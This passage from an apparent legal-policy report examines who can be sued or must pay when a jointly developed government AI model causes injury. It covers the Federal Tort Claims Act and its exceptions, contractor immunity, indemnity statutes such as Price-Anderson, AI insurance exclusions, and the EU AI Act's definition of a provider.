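This second objection is particularly strong for AI because few procurement officials can judge how a model will behave after training, and the company usually has more information and skill. If approval of a dataset or a test plan were enough, a company could protect itself by getting officials to sign off on things that neither side understood. The defence is much easier to justify when an official has seen the specific behaviour and accepted it for a reason.

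Congress could write that distinction into law. The Congressional Research Service lists several ways to respond to *Hencely*, including protecting contractors only when they follow specific government commands, protecting them more broadly, or leaving the matter to the courts. Congress has already passed such a law for contractors that carry out atomic weapons tests, directing injury claims to the government instead of the company. This protected the contractors without relying on a defence created by judges, and injured people still had someone to sue.

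## When an injured person can sue the government

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a government unless it has consented. For most of American history, a person injured by a careless federal employee could usually get compensation only by persuading Congress to pass a private bill, a law for that person's benefit. *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (Contino and Kuersten, 2023) reports that in 1939 and 1940 Congress considered more than 1,700 private bills and passed just over 300. The process took up a lot of Congress's time, and people suspected favouritism.

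### The Federal Tort Claims Act

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for money in federal court, with some exceptions, if a federal employee's negligent or wrongful act on the job causes injury, death or loss of property. The court applies the injury law of the state where the act happened and treats the government roughly as it would treat a private person. In the 2022 fiscal year, the government paid about $525 million under the Act. The employee is personally immune even when an exception in the Act also protects the government, so some injured people have nobody to sue.

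A claimant can't go straight to court. The steps are:

1. Within two years of the injury, the claimant files a written claim with the responsible agency, naming the sum wanted. The two years may start later if the claimant could not have known the cause.
2. The agency settles the claim or denies it. If it has done neither after six months, the claimant may treat the silence as a denial.
3. After a written denial, the claimant has six months to sue.

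The court normally can't award more than the sum in the original claim. If a burned student claims $200,000 and later needs a third operation, the student may recover its cost only by showing new facts or evidence. This rule is hard on claimants in AI accidents, because they have to choose an agency and a sum before seeing the training records.

A judge decides the case without a jury. The injured person cannot recover punitive damages, which courts award against private defendants to punish especially bad conduct, and usually cannot recover legal fees.

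The government can't be held strictly liable under the Federal Tort Claims Act. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about sonic boom damage from military aircraft, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act requires a negligent or wrongful act, however dangerous the activity. A chemist injured by a jointly developed model might win against the company by proving that the model's design was defective, but to win against the United States, the chemist must also show that a federal employee acted negligently or wrongfully.

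### The discretionary function exception

Proof of carelessness may not be enough to win, because Congress kept the government's immunity for claims based on a "discretionary function", whether or not the official abused that discretion. The modern test comes from the Supreme Court's *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988).

In 1979 Kevan Berkovitz, a two-month-old baby, took an oral polio vaccine and caught polio from it. The disease left him almost completely paralysed. His family alleged that one federal office had licensed the vaccine without first receiving safety data that the manufacturer had to submit, and that another had knowingly released an unsafe batch. The government argued that everything a regulator does is discretionary. The justices unanimously rejected this and asked two questions about each act:

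1. Did the employee have a choice? There is no choice if a federal statute, regulation or policy specifically prescribes what to do.
2. Was it the kind of choice that Congress meant to protect, one based on considerations of public policy?

The government is immune only if the answer to both is yes. The licensing office had no discretion to act without the data, so the licensing claim could proceed. The batch claim was closer to what might happen in an AI project. No regulation required the office to test every batch, but the family alleged that it had adopted a policy of testing them all and blocking any that failed. If so, its staff had no discretion to release a failed batch.

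The Supreme Court contrasted two older cases. In one, aviation officials were immune when they certified aircraft after only spot checks, because they had to decide how to use a limited number of inspectors. In the other, the government could be liable for letting a lighthouse fall into disrepair, because neglecting a lighthouse, unlike deciding whether to run one, was not a policy choice.

The Supreme Court's *U.S. v. Gaubert* (1991) made the exception easier for the government to use. A shareholder of a failed savings bank blamed federal regulators who had become involved in the bank's daily business. The Court held that the exception can cover day-to-day decisions as well as high-level planning. If a regulation gives an employee discretion, courts presume that the employee used it for policy reasons. They consider whether the action is "susceptible to policy analysis", not what the employee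 was thinking.

#### Policy reasons invented afterwards

Most federal appeals courts now protect the government from lawsuits over a decision if an official could have made it for policy reasons, even if nobody did. *Immunity for Imaginary Policy in Tort Claims Against the Federal Government* (Sisk, 2025) describes a case about a 370-pound mountain goat that had threatened hikers in Olympic National Park for years. A park official had warned in writing that someone would eventually get hurt, and the park's manual allowed staff to eradicate non-native animals like this one. In 2010 the goat gored Robert Boardman to death. When his widow sued, the government produced a declaration that visitors liked seeing goats. The government won because an official could in theory have weighed visitors' enjoyment against their safety.

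The exception doesn't cover laziness or inattention, because these aren't policy choices. Contino and Kuersten cite court decisions holding that it doesn't protect the government when an inspector skips a machine to take a smoking break, or when staff let mould grow on food at a naval base shop.

The Supreme Court had a chance to settle how real the policy reason must be in *Martin v. United States* (2025). In 2017 an FBI team raided the wrong house near Atlanta after an agent's GPS device led him there. They broke down the door, set off a stun grenade and held a family at gunpoint. The appeals court had ruled against the family, partly because it thought the Constitution protected officers whose acts furthered federal policy and complied with federal law. The justices unanimously rejected that defence because Congress had agreed to liability under state law. They also held that the special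 rule that lets people sue over assaults by law enforcement officers doesn't override the discretionary function exception.

But the justices left it to the lower court to decide whether the exception covered the raid. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025), Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, doubted that it did, because an employee can have a choice without making a policy judgement. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment, also titled *Martin v. United States*, counts nine federal appeals courts that don't require anyone to have actually exercised discretion. Only the Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania, requires the act to be grounded in policy.

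The disagreement could matter to the National Energy Technology Laboratory, the only national laboratory that the Department of Energy staffs with its own employees. The laboratory has sites in Pittsburgh and in Morgantown, West Virginia. Morgantown is in the Fourth Circuit, which has called it largely irrelevant whether officials deliberated. If an employee made a mistake with a model without deliberating, a lawsuit over it could therefore go to trial if the mistake happened in Pittsburgh but be dismissed if it happened in Morgantown, about 75 miles away.

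### Applying the exception to joint training

No court seems to have applied the exception to a federal agency's part in training an AI model, so the closest precedents are cases about vaccines, aircraft and lighthouses.

An agency is probably immune from suit over its choice of a dataset, because it has to weigh scientific value against cost, secrecy and risk, much as the aviation officials weighed safety against the number of inspectors. This immunity would probably protect the Army in the earlier example of laboratory logs that omitted a venting step, even though a careful chemist would have noticed the omission. But if an employee uploads the wrong folder by mistake, that looks more like careless driving, the Supreme Court's example of an act without a policy element. The government might answer that the agency had chosen how much checking it could afford, but that answer is weaker if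 there is no evidence of such a choice.

Setting an evaluation threshold is probably also immune, because officials who accept a 1 per cent failure rate to keep a model useful are making a policy judgement. Misreading the results is not a policy judgement, because a tester who records a score of 89 as 98 has no policy reason for doing so.

Approving a release could go either way, depending on the agency's rules. If they say only that an official should consider safety, the approval is probably immune, even if it was foolish. If they forbid release until an official has found that the model meets a stated standard, *Berkovitz* covers three possibilities:

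- The official approves the model without making the finding. The exception doesn't apply.
- The official finds that the model fails and approves it anyway. The exception doesn't apply here either.
- The official wrongly finds that the model passes. The government is immune only if the finding involved a policy judgement. Deciding whether a model gives "acceptable" help with biology may involve one, but comparing a score with a fixed limit doesn't.

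An injured person has the clearest case when the agency skipped a test that its own rules require. An internal policy can be enough, even without a statute or published regulation, if it is specific and binding.

Failing to install a security patch is harder to classify. LSU Law's *Ministerial Tasks* explains that a government has a duty to maintain what it builds and operates, which suggests that an agency running a model on an unpatched server resembles the neglected lighthouse. But if officials postponed the patch because installing it would have interrupted an important simulation on a supercomputer, a court would probably protect that trade-off. They could not choose to postpone it if a binding directive required them to install it within 14 days.

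A claimant who gets past the exception must still show that a private person would have been liable under state law, and breaking an internal federal rule is not automatically a civil wrong. A court would ask, for instance, whether the agency owed a duty of care to a stranger who downloaded the model, and whether running the missed test would have prevented the injury.

#### Mandatory and vague safety rules

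Suppose one agency's manual reads, "Staff must run the pathogen test before every release and must not release a model that fails." Another agency's manual reads, "Staff should consider appropriate testing." Neither agency runs the test, and someone is hurt. The injured person can sue the first agency but probably not the second, even though the first took safety more seriously when it wrote its manual. A few mandatory words may not be enough to allow a lawsuit. Contino and Kuersten note that courts read a policy as a whole, and isolated commands don't turn a set of suggestions into a binding rule.

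An agency's lawyers may therefore prefer "should" to "must". But *Gaubert* also gives them a reason to write clear rules, because it protects the government when an employee obeys a mandatory regulation. The incentive is to avoid rules that staff might break. An agency risks little by promising to test every model if it expects to have enough people and time. Otherwise it will be tempted to promise less, and Congress or the White House may have to impose the rule.

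The Department of Energy's public statement that people will approve safety decisions for Genesis-Science-1 is probably too vague to remove its discretion.

### The argument over immunity

The case for the discretionary function exception, like the case for the government contractor defence, starts from the idea that voters and Congress should judge policy choices. Money spent on one public safety measure can't go to another, and a court hears only from the person whom the chosen measure failed. A judge who could award damages because an agency accepted a 1 per cent failure rate would in effect be setting the rate for the next model. Officials might also become too cautious and refuse to release a useful medical model, because they would be blamed for injuries it caused but not for deaths it could have prevented.

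Sisk accepts most of this. He thinks Congress was right to keep real policy choices out of injury trials, but argues that the danger disappears when nobody made such a choice. The Act protects decisions "based upon" a discretionary function, and a decision can't be based on reasoning that never took place. The government won 69 of the 78 cases he examined. When it wins, the injured people bear the whole cost of its mistake, which taxpayers could have shared for very little each.

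Sisk has the better argument about invented reasons, and it is especially strong for AI. Almost anything in a training project can be described afterwards as a trade-off between safety, speed and computing power. A court that accepts any plausible trade-off will protect officials who never opened the test report as well as those who thought hard about the danger. Requiring evidence that someone considered the issue at the time, such as a dated memo, would let courts tell these officials apart without remaking the policy. Someone injured by a danger that officials carefully accepted would still lose under Sisk's reading, and their best hope would be a compensation scheme set up by Congress.

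### The laboratory operator's staff

All this applies to federal employees, but the people who handle a joint model often aren't. Congress excluded contractors from the Act, so the United States isn't liable for their carelessness.

In *Logue v. United States* (1973), a federal prisoner killed himself in a Texas county jail that housed prisoners under a federal contract. The contract let federal officials inspect the jail and set standards for it, but they didn't run it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the jail's staff were not federal employees. In *United States v. Orleans* (1976), which followed a car accident on a children's outing, the Court reached the same result for a community group that got all its money from a federal programme. Federal money and detailed federal rules did not make the group's staff federal employees unless the government also supervised the group's day-to-day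 operations.

Contino and Kuersten use hospital staff to illustrate the difference between federal employees and independent contractors. Courts have usually treated nurse anaesthetists at federal hospitals as employees, because a surgeon or anaesthesiologist directs them closely, and contract physicians as independent contractors, because they use their own judgement. A scientist at Berkeley Lab who designs a test for a model seems much more like the physician. So if that scientist forgets to test for a known danger, the injured person generally has no claim against the United States, even though the government owns the building, pays for the work and approved the project.

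The government can still be liable for what its own officials do. In *Logue*, the Court sent the case back for a lower court to consider whether a federal marshal who knew the prisoner was suicidal had been negligent. An injured person could have a similar claim if a Department of Energy official received a warning about a model and ignored a rule on how to handle it. But decisions about how closely to supervise a contractor are usually discretionary.

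That leaves the operator, which may be able to use the government contractor defence if it was following federal instructions.

#### State universities

Some operators have their own immunity. States are generally immune from private lawsuits in federal court, and courts extend this immunity to many public universities. In *Regents of the University of California v. Doe* (1997), a physicist sued the university after Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which it then ran for the Department of Energy, withdrew a job offer. He argued that the university didn't need immunity because the Department had promised to cover its losses, so California would never pay. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the promise did not remove the university's immunity.

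The University of California still manages Berkeley Lab. An injured person would therefore normally have to sue it in California's courts, because since 2019 the Supreme Court has also barred suits against a state in another state's courts without its consent. California allows many negligence claims against its public bodies, but an injured person usually has only six months to file a claim before suing. Someone who waits a year for a federal agency to explain that the tester worked for the university may be too late. Argonne is run by a company belonging to the University of Chicago, a private institution without state immunity. An injured person could therefore find it easier to sue over the same testing error in Illinois than in California.

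### Harm abroad, false information and injured soldiers

Other exceptions in the Act would exclude many people whom an AI model might injure.

The United States is not liable for injuries suffered in a foreign country, no matter where the mistake was made. In one case, Air Force officials in California approved a family's move to a base in Spain that had inadequate medical facilities, and a baby was injured at birth there. The family couldn't sue, even though doctors diagnosed the injury in the United States and the family alleged that the negligence took place in California. If federal staff carelessly approve an open-weight model that injures one user in Detroit and another across the river in Canada, only the user in Detroit could have a claim.

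The Act also excludes claims arising from misrepresentation, even if it was merely careless. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), home buyers who had relied on a faulty federal appraisal couldn't recover what they had overpaid. A company that builds a product around a federal laboratory's mistaken report that a model is reliable would probably lose for the same reason. But in *Block v. Neal* (1983), the Supreme Court let a homeowner sue over an agency's careless supervision of the construction of her house, because that was separate from anything the agency had told her. A person injured by a model would therefore have a better chance with a claim based on careless testing than with one based on the report about it. The Act excludes libel and slander too, which would matter if an agency's model falsely accused a real person of a crime.

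Members of the armed forces can't sue for injuries that arise from their service. This rule isn't in the Act but was created by the Supreme Court in *Feres v. United States* (1950), which included a claim by a soldier who said an Army surgeon had left a towel in his abdomen. The Court has since explained that such suits would interfere with military discipline, and that service members already have a separate system of benefits. Many judges have criticised the rule, including Justice Antonin Scalia, who thought *Feres* was wrongly decided. Congress has made exceptions, such as a 2022 law for people exposed to contaminated water at Camp Lejeune. If a vessel burst at an Army chemistry laboratory because staff skipped a mandatory test of the model that controlled it, an injured visiting student could sue the United States, but a soldier injured on duty there couldn't. An injured civilian employee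 of the Army would usually be limited to federal workers' compensation.

### State secrets

A lawsuit the Act permits can still fail because the evidence is secret. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold information from a lawsuit if disclosing it could reasonably endanger national security. The head of the department must personally consider the matter before invoking the privilege, and a judge decides whether invoking it is justified.

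The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), was brought under the Federal Tort Claims Act. A B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia in 1948, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The widows then settled. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and, according to the families, revealed nothing important about the equipment. Courts then declined to reopen the case.

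The state secrets privilege could protect the training data, test results and logs of a model trained on classified records, which an injured person needs to prove negligence. If the person sues the company instead, the government can step into the lawsuit and claim the privilege there. It did this when five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a company they accused of planning the flights that took them to secret prisons. A federal appeals court dismissed their case in 2010 by six votes to five. Judges sometimes let a case continue on unclassified evidence, which would be easier if agencies wrote an unclassified summary of each serious AI accident.

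### Internationally owned laboratories

Several researchers and politicians have proposed a "CERN for AI", a laboratory where governments would pool their money and computing power to build advanced models together. It is named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries set up by treaty. An injured person might have no single government to sue, and the founding treaty might give the laboratory itself immunity from lawsuits. CERN has such immunity in its host countries, Switzerland and France.

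In the United States, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives international organisations the "same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments if the United States participates in them and the President has designated them. One of these organisations, the World Bank Group's International Finance Corporation, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. Farmers and fishermen who lived nearby sued it in Washington, alleging that the plant had polluted the air, land and water. The corporation claimed the almost complete immunity that foreign governments had in 1945. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled seven to one that it has only the immunity foreign governments have today, which doesn't cover many of their commercial activities.

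The villagers still lost, because an appeals court found in 2021 that their case was really about conduct in India, so the exception for commercial activity in the United States didn't apply. An international AI laboratory with its computers in Europe could make a similar argument about how it trained a model, even if it sold access to American customers. Foreign governments can also be liable for some injuries they cause in the United States, but that rule has exceptions for discretionary functions and misrepresentation. An injured American could therefore face much the same argument about policy choices as in a case against the Department of Energy.

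The governments that set up such a laboratory could decide most of this in its charter. The Supreme Court pointed out in *Jam* that an organisation's charter can specify a different level of immunity. The laboratory's charter could waive immunity for injuries caused by its models, or send claims to an independent tribunal with a fund to pay them. Governments would agree on this much more easily before the laboratory released its first model than after an accident, when each would know how much it stood to pay.

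## Who reimburses whom after a loss

When an injured person wins a lawsuit, someone other than the defendant often pays in the end. A company or laboratory operator that loses in court may recover the money from an insurer, from a partner that promised to indemnify it, or from the government under a contract that repays its costs. These arrangements can determine whether one accident bankrupts a small developer. They can also make accidents more likely, because a party that expects someone else to pay has less reason to be careful.

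### Laboratory operators

The operator of a national laboratory seldom pays a large judgment out of its own money. The University of California runs Berkeley Lab under the Department of Energy's *Contract No. DE-AC02-05CH11231*, which includes the Department's standard clause on insurance and lawsuits. Under that clause, the Department repays the university for liabilities to outsiders that insurance doesn't cover, along with the legal costs. It can refuse if the university's managers caused the loss through wilful misconduct, bad faith or a failure to use prudent business judgement. A scientist who forgets to test a model for a known danger is not a manager in this sense, so taxpayers would normally pay for that mistake. The Department generally also covers the loss if someone sues the scientist personally.

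The contract also limits what the university must pay when its managers show poor business judgement. For this and certain other obligations, the university owes at most 1.25 times its maximum performance fee for the year, which is the most it can earn for running the laboratory well. If that fee were $4 million, the university would pay no more than $5 million of a $30 million legal judgment. The limit does not apply to losses that managers cause through wilful misconduct or bad faith.

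These terms don't depend on the technology, so they cover work on an AI model that falls within the operator's contract. An injured person can't sue the United States over an operator's mistake, but if the person sues the operator and wins, the money may still come from the federal budget. In a cooperative project, the operator can first seek reimbursement from the company for any loss that the product indemnity covers. If that indemnity doesn't apply because of the laboratory's own negligence, the Department pays.

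The Department can keep its promise to repay the operator only if appropriations are available. After a very large judgment, the operator might have to wait for Congress to approve the money.

### Why agencies can't make open-ended promises

A company that trains a model with an agency usually has no comparable promise from the government, and officials generally can't give it one. The Anti-Deficiency Act prohibits federal agencies from committing money before Congress appropriates it, or more than Congress has appropriated. A promise to cover whatever harm a model may cause has no upper limit, so an official who makes one without special authority breaks the Act, and doing so knowingly is a crime.

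An agency can still promise to cover losses up to a fixed sum, such as $2 million, that it has lawfully set aside for the purpose. A company can't avoid the Act through its terms of service, because a standard clause in federal contracts makes commercial terms unenforceable if they would require the government to indemnify the supplier in violation of the Act.

*Hercules v. United States* (1996), a case brought by two chemical manufacturers, shows how strict this rule is. In the 1960s, the government used the Defense Production Act to make manufacturers supply Agent Orange, a herbicide for the Vietnam War, to military specifications. Veterans later sued the manufacturers over illnesses they blamed on the herbicide, and in 1984 the manufacturers settled for $180 million. Hercules paid almost $19 million of this and the William T. Thompson Company about $3 million. The two companies had also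 spent more than $9 million in total on their defence.

Both companies asked the government to repay them. They argued that the government had guaranteed its specifications, and Thompson also argued that it had implicitly promised to cover claims by outsiders. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected these arguments by six votes to two. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that a contracting officer would know that the Anti-Deficiency Act prohibited such an open-ended promise, and so was very unlikely to have made one. Congress had also passed detailed laws allowing some agencies to give indemnities, which would have been unnecessary if indemnities could be implied. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented because he thought the companies should have had a chance to prove their case at trial.

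The companies that settled the Agent Orange lawsuits might have paid nothing if they had kept fighting. *Covering the Contractors* (Bellinger, Anderson and Pei, 2017) describes how an appeals court accepted the government contractor defence for Agent Orange in 2008. A company that settles early to avoid a trial can therefore give up a good defence and then be unable to pass on the cost of the settlement.

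Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Under *Hercules*, such an order would not by itself have obliged the government to repay Anthropic for claims over the results. An AI company that builds to an agency's instructions needs an express indemnity from an official with the legal power to give it.

### Public Law 85-804

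The broadest source of that power is Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958. It allows certain agencies, including the Departments of Defense and Energy, to indemnify contractors for "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks when this would help national defence. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which contains the main federal purchasing rules, sets out the procedure in *50.104-3 Special procedures for unusually hazardous or nuclear risks*. A company requesting indemnity defines the risk, explains how the work exposes it to that risk, and lists its insurance. The agency must find that liability could exceed the financial protection reasonably available and that the company is following government safety requirements. A senior official must approve the request.

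The Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard clause, *52.250-1 Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (2026), covers claims by outsiders and the company's employees for death, injury and property damage, as well as damage to the company's and the government's property. It doesn't cover lost profits on damaged property or anything that insurance pays for. It usually wouldn't cover a leak of personal records either.

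The indemnity has no fixed dollar limit. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *50.102-3 Limitations on exercise of authority* (2026) lets an agency head authorise one that exceeds the amount Congress has appropriated. Other commitments above $150 million under this law require 60 days' notice to Congress's armed services committees, but indemnities do not. The main control is that the agency head must later find a payment "just and reasonable" before the government makes it.

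The Price-Anderson indemnity clause excludes only wilful misconduct or bad faith by the company's principal officials, and then only for the government's own claims and damage to the company's property. An injured outsider's claim stays covered. This protects the injured person, but taxpayers may have to pay when executives knowingly take a serious risk. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) describes a broader exclusion, for liability that results from a contractor's gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

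Nothing in the wording prevents an AI model from qualifying, because the agency and the company define the danger in each contract. The danger can be new and non-nuclear. The definition in Berkeley Lab's contract, for example, covers work on COVID-19 tests, equipment, treatments and vaccines from 13 March to 30 June 2020. This also suggests that officials can read "national defence" broadly in an emergency. A military model that runs experiments with explosives could plausibly qualify, but the case would be much harder to make for Genesis-Science-1, a general model for civilian science.

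Defining the risk would be difficult even for the military model. "Any unexpected behaviour" would probably be too vague for officials to approve, while a list of known dangers would leave out any that nobody had found yet. The government's liability also doesn't increase if the company's insurance cover shrinks after approval, so a company whose insurer adds an AI exclusion at the next renewal could have to pay the excluded part of a loss itself.

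Military research has its own indemnity law, which the Pentagon's supplementary purchasing rules (DFARS) explain in *235.070-1 Indemnification under research and development contracts*. It also covers unusually hazardous risks, but the loss must arise from the "direct performance of the contract". Training a new model is usually research, so a joint military project would probably start with this law. An explosion during a test run should count as direct performance, but an accident two years later, when soldiers are using the finished model, might not. If a contract includes both research and other work, the Pentagon can add a Public Law 85-804 indemnity for the part that the research law can't cover, according to DFARS section 250.104-3-70.

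### The swine flu programme

Congress can also take over the risk of a single programme. In early 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one, President Gerald Ford proposed to vaccinate the whole country. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits, and the manufacturers would not supply the vaccine without cover. In August Congress passed a law under which injured people could sue only the United States. They could use the legal arguments that state law would have allowed against a manufacturer, including strict liability, and the government could recover its payments from negligent manufacturers.

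More than 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme in December. The epidemic never came, but some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. People filed more than 4,000 claims totalling over $3 billion, and the government eventually paid roughly $90 million, or about $2 for each person vaccinated.

The insurers were right to expect many claims, though the final cost was a small fraction of the amount claimed. The law gave injured people a defendant that could certainly pay. Congress could do the same for an AI model that the government commissioned for a specific purpose. This would be harder for open-weight models, because once people have downloaded copies, nobody can count the users or end the programme.

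### The Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 now requires the Department of Energy to indemnify its contractors whenever their work carries a risk of nuclear liability. The indemnity also covers anyone else who may be legally liable for an accident in the United States arising from that work, even if they have no contract with the Department. It applies even after gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Congress waived the Anti-Deficiency Act for these indemnities. The limit is about $16.6 billion per accident, according to the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Coverage and DOE Transport of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025). The Department can grant the indemnity until the end of 2065, according to the American Nuclear Society.

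In 1957, the Senate concluded that the Act would protect an airline if one of its badly maintained aircraft engines caused a crash into a reactor. By the same reasoning, the Act should protect an AI company whose model opens the wrong valve at one of the Department's nuclear facilities and releases radioactive material. If the model started an ordinary chemical fire in the next building, the Act would not apply. The Act can therefore protect an AI company only when its model contributes to a nuclear accident, however dangerous the model may be in other ways.

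Under a cooperative research agreement, the indemnity covers a laboratory operator's nuclear work if that work falls within the operator's main contract. The Department decides case by case whether the indemnity also covers the partner's own nuclear work, considering especially whether the Department benefits directly.

Payments since 1998 have stayed far below the limit. Landowners near the former Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado settled for $375 million over plutonium contamination. At the Hanford site in Washington State, a jury awarded about $545,000 to two of the six plaintiffs in a test trial. In 2019 a subcontractor accidentally broke open a sealed source of radioactive caesium at the University of Washington. Cleanup, rebuilding and other costs came to about $150 million, and more than 200 researchers and staff had to move. The university case is a warning for joint AI work because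 it shows that a small physical mistake in a shared building can cost far more than a small company has.

In return for the indemnity, contractors accept federal nuclear safety rules, and the Department can fine them for violations. The possibility of fines gives contractors some reason to be careful even when the government pays the damages.

### The SAFETY Act

The SAFETY Act of 2002 instead limits what the company owes. The Department of Homeland Security can designate a product, service or piece of software as anti-terrorism technology if its specific purpose is to prevent, detect or deter terrorism or to limit the resulting harm. The department also sets how much liability insurance the seller must carry. If people claim that the technology failed in a terrorist attack, they can sue only the seller, in federal court, and the seller's liability is capped at the amount of that insurance.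 If the required insurance were $20 million and the losses were $500 million, the injured people could recover at most $20 million from the seller, and the Act would not require the government to pay the rest.

A seller can also apply for certification, which requires a closer review of the technology's design, safety and performance. Certification creates a presumption that the government contractor defence applies. An injured person can overcome that presumption only by proving that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when giving information to the department.

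An AI model that looks for explosives in X-ray images could qualify, and so could one that checks synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. A general-purpose model probably couldn't, because countering terrorism is not its specific purpose. The Act doesn't protect even a designated model if it causes an ordinary accident. A significant change to the technology can also end the designation, which is a problem for a developer that retrains its model every few months.

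Agencies must consider this Act before using Public Law 85-804 for technology that could qualify. For most civilian agencies, the Secretary of Homeland Security must first give advice and the White House budget director must approve the indemnity.

### Channelling and the proposals to copy it

Nuclear law also avoids much of the argument over how to divide blame. Under Price-Anderson, injured people can sue anyone who may be responsible, but the Department's indemnity pays all the claims from an accident in its contractors' work. The Department calls this economic channelling. International nuclear treaties use legal channelling, under which people can claim only from the operator of the nuclear facility and don't have to prove fault. Under either system, an injured person doesn't have to work out which supplier made the faulty part.

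The United States combines this with layers of insurance for commercial reactors. A plant owner buys $500 million of private cover, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the covered reactors contribute up to $165.9 million for each reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total at about $16.3 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. Congress has promised to do whatever it considers necessary to compensate people for losses above that limit, but it would have to decide on the funding after the accident.

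*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for AI events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Injured people could sue only the model's developer, and they would not have to prove that it was at fault. The law would cap the developer's liability and require the developer to carry insurance.

Exclusive liability for a jointly developed model would remove the need to prove whether the laboratory's data or the company's training caused the disaster. The laboratory might still bear some responsibility, because a party with exclusive liability can generally seek money from others afterwards, as Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. But a company would gain little from that right if the government was immune and had never promised an indemnity.

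One objection to a cap is that it weakens a company's reason to be careful, because the company pays nothing for harm beyond the cap. Trout replies that every company's losses are already capped, because it can't pay more than it owns. A start-up worth $1 billion would go bankrupt whether it caused $2 billion or $50 billion of damage. If the law sets the cap well above the company's worth and requires the company to buy insurance, the company will pay for more of the risk through its premiums, and an insurer with billions at stake will want to inspect its work. Trout also argues that a cap far above $200 billion would probably reduce AI development without making it safer.

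This reply works only if legislators set the cap high enough and insurers can provide the cover. The largest dedicated AI policies that Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report have limits of $50 million, or one four-thousandth of $200 billion. If Congress set the cap at what insurers now offer, even a start-up could owe less than it would under ordinary injury law. A government guarantee could make up the difference, but taxpayers would then carry most of the risk.

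Nuclear experience gives Trout's argument some support. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that insurers put considerable effort into pricing the risk of each reactor site. It also notes that policy limits protect them from truly catastrophic losses, so they, like the plant owner, have only a limited incentive to prevent a disaster. With AI, people may also disagree about what counts as an insurable incident, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out. Instruments can detect a radiation leak, but it would be much harder to establish that a terrorist succeeded because of a model's advice and not because of a textbook.

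### What private insurers will cover

Most AI risk still falls under insurance policies that don't mention AI. If a company's model injures someone, its general liability policy may cover the claim because nothing in the policy excludes it. Insurers call this silent coverage. It can help the injured person, but the insurer hasn't priced the risk and may contest the claim.

Insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from their coverage. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, filed optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own versions. State regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of such forms. The standard definition covers any learning system that is trained on data and can create content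 or responses, including computer code. Genesis-Science-1 would plainly fall within it, so a university that plans to run the model has reason to check whether its next policy renewal contains the exclusion.

Some insurers now sell dedicated AI cover for losses such as false outputs, data leaks and copyright infringement, but it is expensive and often narrow. Trout and colleagues think companies could buy cover worth billions by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on safety standards. Trout works for an AI insurance business, so some optimism is to be expected, but they discuss the obstacles frankly. The worst is that many losses may occur at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80 per cent of the models that businesses use through paid connections, so one defect could produce thousands of claims in a week.

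For this reason, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model for now and cover only what the customer can control. Suppose a hospital connects a model to a drug pump and a patient receives an overdose. The policy might pay if the hospital's staff set up the connection badly, but not if the model itself produced the wrong dose. Without good logs, it is often impossible to tell which happened. A hospital that ran the weights of Genesis-Science-1 without Arcee's record-keeping software would probably need its own logs to prove such a claim.

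For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues suggest an insurer owned by the AI companies, with the government covering losses above a set amount. In return, the government could require security measures and collect premiums. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of dangerous abilities, which no private tester could produce. In a joint project, the government may already have those scores, and having to pay for the worst accidents would give it a financial reason to act on the scores.

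## Which party AI safety laws treat as the developer

Indemnities and insurance policies determine who bears a loss after an accident. AI safety laws apply whether or not anyone has been hurt, and require a model's developer to document the model, study its dangers and sometimes let outsiders check the work. Legislators mostly assumed the developer would be a single company. In a joint project, an agency may have started the work, a laboratory may have supplied the data and a company may have run the training, so lawyers first have to work out which of them the law treats as the developer.

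### The EU's definition of a provider

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider bears the duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Article 3 defines a provider as a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether it charges for the model or gives it away.

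Public bodies have no general exemption, and an organization can be the provider without doing any of the training. If a health ministry pays a company to train a model and then publishes it under the ministry's name, the ministry is the provider, even if none of its staff know how the model was trained. If the company publishes the model under its own name instead, the company is the provider.

Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. A university that releases a model's weights for free might argue that it isn't engaged in commercial activity. That argument is weak if the university uses its licence to invite businesses to build products on the model. Nonprofits can also engage in commercial activity under EU product law.

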